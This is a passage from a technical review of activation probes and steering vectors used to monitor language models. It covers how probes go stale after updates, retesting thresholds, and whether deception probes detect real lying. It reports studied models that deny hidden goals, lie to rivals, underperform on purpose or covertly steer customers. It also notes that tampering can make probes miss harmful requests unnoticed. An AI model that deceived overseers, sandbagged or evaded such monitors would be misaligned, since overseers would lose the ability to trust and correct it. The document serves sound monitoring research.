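All the competing methods used activations from the same model, so the experiment doesn't compare activations with a separate text monitor. Each answer was also a single token chosen from two options, with no written reasoning. When an agent works for hours, its activations may contain more information that is hard to recover from a paraphrase, or its text may contain more evidence.

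Mild evidence suggests that monitors need less training data when they read activations than when they read text. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes with only 32 examples from the setting where the probes would run. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best text monitor, but that monitor had received no examples. A fair test would give both the same data and plot their accuracy against the number of examples.

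The saving in computation is better established, but it depends on what the probe is compared with. Gao found that capturing activations added no measurable delay for a single request and 0.067% for a batch of eight, not counting the probe itself. But text classifiers can also need very little computation. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), Advani used simple classifiers based on word frequencies to detect agents that wrongly reported success. For the same number of human reviews, the classifiers found four to eight times as many false reports as the best language-model judge, and ran 3,300 times faster. A developer who wants to justify a probe by the computation it saves should therefore test it against a classifier like this as well as against a large language model.

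## What happens to a probe when the model is updated

A probe's score depends on the model's activations, so updating the model can change the score the probe gives the same conversation. A text classifier's score is unaffected by the update. If the developer keeps the old probe and threshold, the probe reads activations that differ from those in its training data. It may then rank harmful requests less accurately. Or it may rank them as well as before but raise fifteen times as many false alarms, an increase the usual ranking test cannot detect.

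### Why an old probe misreads a new model

In the three-number example, a probe with weights (0.5, −1, 2) and a bias of −1 gave a request with the activation (2, 1, 1.5) a score of 2, enough to raise an alarm. Suppose the same request produces the activation (2, 1.4, 1.2) after an update. The score is now 1, or 0.73 after the sigmoid, which is below the threshold of 0.8. The probe raises no alarm, even if the model answers the request exactly as before. The direction of the change matters more than its size, since a much larger move, to (4, 2, 1.5), would have left the score at 2.

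Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. LoRA, a common form that needs relatively little compute, trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Fine-tuning normally has no objective that keeps the model's activations close to those an existing probe was trained on. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. Engineers design it to preserve the model's outputs, so it tends to change the activations less than fine-tuning does.

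Replacing the model with a separately trained one is the most drastic change. The new activations may contain a different number of values, and then the old probe cannot compute a score. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that even if the number is the same, two models can use different coordinates. When they do, the seventh value in one model has no particular relation to the seventh in the other.

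### How often probes go stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and ran them unchanged on updated versions. The probes looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe requests among safe ones with similar wording. The 12 updates were:

- five quantisation methods;
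- three LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, refusals and the removal of personal information;
- the same three adapters merged into the model's weights;
- one adapter trained on top of a quantised model, a method called QLoRA.

Duan trained five probes for each of six layers, which gave 2,520 usable test cells, each a combination of one model, monitoring task, update, layer and probe. Only probes with an original AUROC of at least 0.75 counted. Duan treated a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or ended below 0.70.

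| Update | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all five methods | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Merging the adapters made almost no difference, so the cause was the change in weights, not how the software applied it. The table's cells are far from independent, because all the fine-tuning results come from eight adapters, four for each model. The percentages therefore describe those adapters better than they describe fine-tuning in general.

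Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with a large drop in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the refusal task. A developer can't reliably use the subject of the fine-tuning data to predict which probes will degrade. Fine-tuning on personal information damaged the probes for personal information most, but fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable.

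The information the probes needed had usually survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan then tried a repair that needs no labels, called realignment. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that converts each new activation into something close to the old one. The old probe then reads the converted activation:

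s = w · (A h_new) + b

In a separate set of 216 cells, realignment repaired all 111 that needed repair. The standard for success was lenient, since a probe whose AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The typical result was much better. Probes for harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.951 before the updates and 0.954 to 0.958 after realignment.

Bakker and Louizos describe every activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed reference texts, which avoids fitting a matrix for each new model. Because every model can process the same texts, a probe trained on these angles can run on a model of another size or family. On average, a transferred probe kept at least 85% of its advantage over chance, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on its own model would have about 0.84 on another. Some transfers were worse, and on one set of trivia questions AUROC fell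 from 0.891 to 0.725. These probes also held up better than ordinary ones when developers updated the model they were trained on.

A deployed probe has to do more than rank prompts. Duan also measured recall at a 1% false-positive rate. For high-stakes situations, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median recall fell by 11.7 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allows only one or two false positives. It also doesn't measure how many false alarms the old threshold would cause on the new model.

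### The same ranking with six times the false alarms

Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose the scores of harmful requests have a mean of 3 and the same spread, so that 75% of them exceed the threshold. An update now changes every score s to

s′ = 1.2s + 0.5

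A request raises an alarm if its new score, 1.2s + 0.5, is above 2.326, which means its old score, s, was above (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2, or 1.522. About 6.4% of harmless requests meet that condition. Recall also rises, to 93%. AUROC is 0.983 both before and after because the update doesn't change how requests rank by score.

An update can also make a probe flag too few inputs. If every score s became 0.8s − 0.2, the false alarm rate would fall to 0.08% and recall to 44%, while AUROC would stay at 0.983.

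Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both patterns in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept the probes and thresholds fixed across 16 updates between publicly released models. They repeated two of the updates on a second dataset, giving 18 test cells. The table shows five of them.

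| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

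When the Mistral base model was updated, the average false-positive rate rose about 15-fold, from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives a higher ratio, 17.4, because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the data. A service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts a day would go from about 100 false alarms a day to about 1,500. AUROC changed by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells, so none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

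The update from Mistral Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. An operator who tracked only the number of alarms would see fewer user complaints and miss that the share of harmful prompts caught had halved.

False alarms at least doubled in nine of the ten cells that began with a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions). In the eight cells that began with an instruction-following model, they doubled in one, fell by more than half in another, and stayed between those limits in the other six. Deployed chatbots are instruction-following models, so these eight cells are probably the better guide to them. But Shire and Kim also formatted most of the base-model prompts differently, so the starting model may not explain the difference.

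The toy example describes most of these changes well. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old harmless scores to match the mean and standard deviation measured after the update, then counted how many crossed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 cells from the second half of the study. It was that close in 17 of the 22 cells where the rate had moved noticeably.

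The two studies found different losses from fine-tuning. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model themselves, the median loss of AUROC was about 0.009, compared with 0.037 for Duan's LoRA cells. Shire and Kim could not explain the difference. One possible reason is that they used the layer where each probe ranked best, while Duan pooled six fixed layers.

### Checks that detect the damage

Shire and Kim compared ways of detecting a changed false-positive rate, using 156 cells that covered many layers of the base models. They counted a cell as damaged if its rate had at least doubled or halved, and about 103 cells met that criterion.

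| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of false alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The developer can estimate the rate using only the harmless prompts that were used to set the threshold. The developer scores them on the new model, calculates the mean and standard deviation, and works out what share of a normal distribution with those values would exceed the threshold. In the example, the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, so the estimate rises from 1% to 6.4% and the check raises a flag.

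Counting the stored prompts that exceed the threshold is simpler and works about equally well. It makes some mistakes because only about ten of 1,000 harmless prompts exceed a 1% threshold, so a few chance crossings can change the verdict. Storing more prompts would reduce these mistakes.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can use the stored prompts' new scores to choose a new threshold. In the example, the new threshold is 1.2 × 2.326 + 0.5, or 3.29, which returns the false-positive rate to 1% and recall to 75%. When Shire and Kim did this in the nine cells from the first half of their study, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%. A developer who wants a certified limit can choose the threshold from the same scores with the stricter rule that Gao used.

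The reset does not guarantee a return of recall to its earlier level. For the Mistral base model in the table, recall was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it and 35.1% after the reset. The updated probe had detected more because it flagged more inputs of every kind, so the reset removed the extra detections along with the false alarms.

Harmless prompts alone can't show that an update has reduced a probe's recall. Suppose the update changes the harmless scores as before, but the harmful scores now have a mean of 2.9 instead of 4.1. The stored harmless prompts give the same new threshold, 3.29, and the same 1% false-positive rate, but recall is only 37%. To detect this, the developer has to score labelled harmful prompts on the new model, preferably some from each category of harm, since an update can affect one category and not the others.

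The stored prompts, like any calibration set, must resemble the prompts the model receives in real use. Shire and Kim also showed that someone who tampers with the update or the stored prompts can make a probe miss harmful requests without setting off these checks.

Realigning activations doesn't remove the need to reset the probe's threshold. Shire and Kim realigned activations for 27 updates and fine-tuned models and kept the old thresholds. With one common way of fitting the alignment matrix, the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With another, which allows only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. A developer whose probe has lost its ranking ability may therefore need to realign it and then set a new threshold.

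### What a retest rule would contain

The US military requires retests after changes but leaves each programme to decide how large a change must be to require one. For probes, the evidence suggests that developers shouldn't base this decision on the apparent size of the update. In Shire and Kim's fine-tuning experiment, 25 steps of training on safety data raised the false-positive rate at the worst layer to 21 times its target. After 100 steps, it was 10 times the target. After the same numbers of steps on general instructions, it was at most about 1.6 times the target. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a rule that exempted short runs would have exempted the worst case. Similarity between models is no safer a guide. The Llama 3 and 3.1 base models scored at least 0.993 out of 1 on a standard measure of activation similarity, yet the update tripled false positives.

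Any change to the weights, or to the text that the software adds around a user's prompt, should therefore trigger a retest. That text changed in three of Shire and Kim's updates, and false alarms at least doubled in two of them, although the weights had also changed. The threshold also needs testing after quantisation, because Duan's reassuring results are mostly about AUROC. Moving the same weights to another type of graphics processor appears to need only a brief check. In one test of this, the activations changed slightly at nearly every layer, but the false-positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its old value.

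A written rule could specify:

- **Data:** a protected store of harmless prompts from real use, and labelled harmful prompts for each category the probe covers.
- **Measurements:** the false-positive rate and recall at the deployed threshold, and AUROC to show whether a reset could be enough.
- **Limits:** the largest acceptable change in each measurement, fixed before the test.
- **Response:** whether to reset the threshold, realign the activations, train a new probe or keep the old model in service.
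- **Baseline:** a comparison with the probe's original validation as well as with the previous version.

The choice of baseline matters because small changes compound. Four updates that each multiply false alarms by 1.5 would together multiply them by about five, yet each would stay within a limit that forbids doubling from one version to the next.

The number of test cases limits what the rule can enforce. With 100 labelled harmful prompts and a recall of 75%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a five-point fall. The test should also use the same false-positive rate that the probe runs at. Of the 11 cells that Shire and Kim counted as damaged at a 1% false-positive target, five were within the limits at 5%.

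A developer with many probes may not have time to test every one at every layer. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. It ranked the risks better than simple averages did for new kinds of update, but had little advantage over them for a new language model. Developers can use such predictions to decide which probes to test first, but shouldn't use them in place of testing.

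### Whether steering vectors survive an update

A steering vector has the same weakness in principle, since the developer computes it from one version's activations and adds it to another's. There is much less evidence for this than there is for probes.

Quantisation again looks fairly harmless. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) computed steering vectors for four models at full precision and again after 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation. The cosine similarity between old and new vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, was at least 0.989 for 8-bit models and 0.945 for 4-bit ones. An old vector would therefore probably still work, but the paper only steered quantised models with their own new vectors. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) did reuse old steering unchanged. It made two small models less toxic by adding a different mixture of vectors to each token. On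 4-bit versions of these models, toxicity was not significantly higher with the old steering than with steering fitted afresh. At worst, the increase was 14% of the toxicity that remains under ordinary steering.

Fine-tuning can undo the effect of steering while leaving the intervention almost intact. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five models to stop them from refusing harmful requests, and the average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. After ordinary fine-tuning on data in which about one example in 1,000 was a refusal, the rate rose to 61%, although the training had reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. A developer who checked only that the edit was still in place would have missed the return of refusals. After a different kind of training on other data, the refusal rate was only 7%, so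 the outcome depends heavily on the training.

Steering vectors vary widely in how well they transfer between released versions of a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in base models and then applied them to the instruct versions. The vectors kept 94% of their benefit in one model, 74% in another and 55% in a third. A vector from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 7B made the instruct version worse. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found in experiments on small models that a vector moved between separately trained models can push behaviour the opposite way.

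The strength of steering doesn't carry over to a different model either. At the layers Bhandari and Wade steered, the average activation had a length of about 9 in Llama 3.1 8B and 403 in Gemma 2 9B. A vector of length 8 would be nearly as long as the activation in Llama but only 2% as long in Gemma.

None of these experiments ran the steering equivalent of Shire and Kim's probe test, which would fix a vector, its layer and its strength, then measure the intended effect and side effects across a series of releases. Such a test would also have to measure each new model without steering. Quantising Mistral 7B to 4 bits cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before Bhandari and Wade applied any steering, and a developer who tested only the steered version could have blamed the vector for that drop.

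## Deception probes: does a probe detect what its label says?

Retesting a probe requires correctly labeled examples. An expert can usually tell from the text whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack, but whether a model is deceiving someone depends on what it believes and what it is trying to achieve, which may not be clear from what it writes. This makes deception the hardest property to show that a probe detects.

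### The probe that later work builds on

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each training example began with an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a simple factual statement that the researchers wrote into the model's reply. They left out the last five tokens, so the activations came from fragments such as "The blue whale is the", which are not yet true or false. The reply was the same under both instructions, and the probe learned to tell which instruction had come before it.

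The tests were more realistic. In one, the model made an illegal trade on inside information and then had to answer its manager's questions about it. In others, it deliberately did badly on safety tests or played a character with a reason to lie. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, and reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens exceed. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and two have only five tokens each, all high-scoring. The short replies are 2% of the replies but 0.05% of the tokens, so a threshold based on tokens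 can flag both instead of one. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on the role-play test from 96% to 73.2%.

The probe also reacted to things other than deception. It flagged some completely honest replies, and Natarajan and colleagues cite later work in which probes of this type flagged fiction and harmless role play. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the probe partly responds to scenarios about deception. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues pointed out that the deception in their data was visible in the transcript or the model's written reasoning. Their tests therefore can't show whether the probe would detect a lie that isn't evident from the text.

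### Two labels that agree on every training example

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.689, but on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Training with instructions about being dishonest under pressure raised the MASK figure to 0.697. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but only because the team picked them after seeing the test results. A single probe chosen in advance reached 0.721. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception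 worries them and train a probe for it.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can score this far below chance. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

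One model, trained by reward, lied to rivals every time. On these lies, the probe's AUROC was 0.006 for detecting the truth and therefore 0.994 for detecting the answer the game calls for. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could still be read from the activations, so the first probe's failure was not evidence that the model had hidden it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have helped, and one-character answers in a game are very different from deception in real use. But more testing on allies would not have exposed the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes that both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

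The 2025 probe has a similar ambiguity, because its training label was the instruction and not the lie. If a model lies in a share d₁ of cases when told to deceive and d₀ when told to be honest, and the two instructions are equally common, the instruction matches actual lying in this share of cases:

½ [(1 − d₀) + d₁]

With d₁ at 90% and d₀ at 5%, the lie and instruction labels match in 92.5% of cases, so only the other 7.5% can show whether a probe detects lies or instructions. Jayabahu also tested probes of this type on inserted replies that stated no value and so contained no lie. The probes still distinguished the two instructions.

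### Why lies on request are poor stand-ins

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. It argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The examples that are easy to produce may involve quite different computations inside the model.

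A model that lies because its prompt told it to may simply be following instructions. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, without intending to affect what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues compare such a reflex to an opossum playing dead.

Whether false statements in role play are deceptive is also unclear, because an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with descriptions of its posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written such prompts, it often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the same weakness, since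 its prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

A model can say something false by mistake, without deceiving anyone, and a prompt can turn a lie into a mistake by changing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, although it readily dropped characters it had been asked to play, so it may have believed the claim.

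Even a deliberately wrong answer isn't always deceptive. When Gemma 3 27B was asked for a one-letter answer to a question about making a virus more dangerous, it often gave the wrong letter and then wrote that the error was deliberate.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether a probe trained on such examples detects strategic deception, though they don't rule out that it does.

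### What a valid example needs

A valid positive example needs evidence that the model believed the truth in that conversation, not just in a different one, and that it misled someone because of the effect on that person's beliefs. Researchers can look for evidence of the second by changing the scenario. For example, if the manager in the trading test already has proof of the inside tip, a model that lies strategically has little reason to deny it, but one that denies by reflex would probably do so anyway.

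Most researchers have settled for a simpler target, statements the model believes are false. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects such lies from several settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a version for its main test in which a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Cooney and colleagues report that probes and another type of detector did little better than chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

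Some of the labels may be wrong, however. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels in one setting, which consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. Its judgments conflicted with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. The model can also be wrong, but their manual spot checks suggested that about a third of the underlying questions have faulty answer keys.

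To get firmer labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and deny it. One type believes the user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, and its written reasoning explains why. When asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deceptive replies that a detector flags (recall) and the share of honest replies that it clears. Random guessing scores 0.5.

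| Detector | Lies on request | Trained hidden beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first method's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of its failure came from the threshold. The method also performed at chance when a prompt, rather than training, produced the gender secret, so the kind of lie matters as well as its origin.

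These labels are biased toward detectable lies, because researchers can label a response as a lie only if they have some way other than the probe to detect it. Here they used the model's written reasoning, which helps explain why a language model that could read the reasoning had the best balanced accuracy, 0.82.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results from larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

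- the conversation clearly states it;
- the model says it reliably once the researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

The lies used for training contradict either the conversation or well-known facts, so the team could label them without studying each model. They then tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each probe had to separate a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without the example the model may not have believed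 it had the goal. They may be right, but their explanation reclassifies the probe's apparent misses as correct answers, and some of the evidence for it comes from another method of interpreting activations.

In one test, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and a lie for the other. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which no monitor could do from the denial alone. However, a simpler method worked about as well across the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

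The eighth model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Perhaps the model has this goal only when it is talking to business customers. But its training also kept its behaviour with free users close to the original model's, so any other trace of the training that the probe might detect would be weaker there too. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have caught almost none of its false denials with this probe.

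### Control tasks and randomised networks

Researchers have developed several checks on what a probe has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined how much of a probe's accuracy came from the activations and how much from the probe's capacity to memorise. Their probes identified parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising the label for each word.

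selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the control task showed how much the larger one could memorise.

Later work questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy dropped when the network had random weights, so control accuracy doesn't measure the probe alone.

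A control task can't expose a shortcut. A probe that detects the instruction to deceive would do well on its real task and badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but here the activations would encode the instruction.

Researchers developed network randomisation as a check on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the networks' weights with random ones and, in a second test, trained networks on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced nearly the same maps with random weights as with trained ones, so their maps couldn't explain what a network had learned. Two simpler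 methods passed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome depends on the images and the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes a modified version of the test.

A developer can also train the same probe on activations from a language model with random weights. If the new probe does almost as well, the words of the prompt are enough to separate the cases. If it does much worse, the original probe uses something the model learned, which could still be the topic of deception rather than deception itself.

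### Removing cues and changing the subject

A more direct test is to delete the part of the prompt that might reveal the answer. An independent researcher described such a test in a 2026 forum post. A probe for whether a model believes someone is monitoring it had an AUROC of 1.00. When the researcher deleted the tag marking the user as a free user, AUROC fell to 0.50. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The researcher concluded that the probe had detected the tag rather than the belief.

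This conclusion is too strong. The tag was also how the model could infer that someone was monitoring it, so without the tag even a perfect probe would have fallen to 0.50. A fairer test would give the model the same information in other words, or include the tag where the model has no reason to act on it.

For deception, the equivalent is a set of cases in which the rival explanations disagree:

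| Case | Deception | Instruction to deceive | Deception as subject | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, the model answers truthfully | No | Yes | No | No |
| The model accurately summarises a fraud trial | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model makes an honest mistake | No | No | No | Yes |
| The model misleads a user with a true statement | Yes | No | No | No |

A probe that flags any of the first three cases is responding to something other than deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't aim to catch the fourth, because they train their probes only on false statements.

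Testing a probe on new subjects is useful mainly when the shortcut doesn't also work on them. The 2025 probe did well in several unfamiliar scenarios, but all of them contained visible deception. A small change to the training statements can reveal more than a new subject. Natarajan and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which earlier truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on.

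### Removing the probe's direction

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on what the probe measures. The developer removes from each activation the part that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

In the three-number example, w is (0.5, −1, 2) and the first request's activation is (2, 1, 1.5). w · h is 3 and w · w is 5.25, so ablating w changes the activation to about (1.71, 1.57, 0.36). Its weighted sum is now 0, as it would be for any other request, so the probe gives every request the same score. If the behaviour stops, and removing a random direction doesn't stop it, the model was relying on that direction. If the behaviour continues, the model may produce it in another way, or later layers may restore what the ablation removed.

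A second forum post from 2026 proposes requiring an ablation test before trusting a probe. The post tests directions for refusal and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families. Some directions detected a behaviour and changed it when added to the activations, but did not remove it when ablated. In Gemma 2, ablating a refusal direction computed from average activations raised refusals by 3 percentage points. Ablating a version corrected for variation unrelated to refusal lowered them by 17 points.

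The proposed check selects either the plain or the corrected direction, ablates it, and raises an alarm if the confidence interval for the change in behaviour includes zero. In 22 test cells covering two behaviours, neither of them deception, it recovered all 17 directions that had a causal effect and raised an alarm for the other five. The test was small, and the rule for choosing between directions was set using the same 22 cells.

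The post about the monitoring tag combines several checks into an audit. A probe has to outperform simple text statistics, and both steering and ablation have to change behaviour more than random directions do. If evidence is missing, the audit gives a weaker verdict. The author has applied the audit to three probes. For a well-known refusal direction, ablation cut refusals from 79% to 47%, while ablating a random direction changed them by about 2 percentage points. For the 2025 deception probe, the verdict was insufficient evidence, because its developers had published no test of whether the direction affects behaviour.

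### When a correlate is good enough

A monitor can work without reading anything the model uses to produce the behaviour. Smith and colleagues give the example of a signal that differs between true and false statements, whoever made them. The signal could be a side product of the model's computation, so ablating it might leave the model's lies unchanged, but it would still help to detect them. Jayabahu found a direction that ranked the truth perfectly in a model that always lied to rivals, but adding that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A failed ablation test is therefore weak evidence against a probe that only raises alarms. The failure matters much more if the developer plans to suppress deception by changing activations along the same direction.

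Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a lie detector can be one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. They think it is well out of reach for a detector to support stronger claims, such as 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal.

A correlate is enough for the weak hope if an alarm only prompts a closer look and the developer has measured the error rates under operating conditions. It is not enough if the developer relies on the absence of an alarm as evidence, because the correlate might be missing from the deception that matters. Further training can also break the link between the correlate and deception. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning, although nobody had trained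 the models to evade the probes.

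## Whether a steering vector works for the reason given

A steering vector, like a deception probe, may not capture the concept it is named after. A developer builds the vector from examples of the concept and finds that it changes the model's behaviour as hoped, but the examples may have differed in other ways, any of which could have caused the change. SteerCheck, an audit that Luo and colleagues published in August 2026, tests for this by comparing a vector with hundreds of others that disturb the model equally. In the main case, a vector meant to reduce sycophancy had a large effect but failed the audit.

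### How paired examples become a vector

To build such a vector, a developer might take a prompt in which the user states a false belief and pair a reply that corrects the user with one that agrees. As with the toy politeness vector, the developer subtracts the second reply's activation from the first's:

d = h⁺ − h⁻

The steering vector is the average of d over all the pairs. Averaging cancels whatever varies at random between pairs, but it keeps everything that differs consistently. In one dataset that Luo and colleagues used, the reply labelled positive always began with "No" and the other with "Yes". A vector built from those pairs could represent a preference for the word "No" as well as a willingness to correct people.

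Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found that steering vectors meant to capture social acceptability mostly encoded which answer letter to choose. They built the vectors from questions about social norms in which answer A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Steering towards the more acceptable answer raised the model's preference for it by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. When they reassigned the letters so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the same vectors still raised the preference for the letters that had originally marked the more acceptable answers, by 3.00, but lowered the preference for the intended meaning by 0.33.

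The result varied between models and tasks. When the team also changed the symbols and the order of the answers, one of the four models followed an answer's meaning more than its letter. On a different dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning overall. A developer therefore can't assume which of the two a steering vector will follow.

A similar problem arises when developers contrast a model's correct answers with its mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that almost always answered "entailment" when they got a contradiction wrong. Subtracting the mistakes from the correct answers then gives a vector for the label "contradiction", whether or not it improves the reasoning. One remedy is to balance correct answers and mistakes within each class before subtracting.

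### How the audit works

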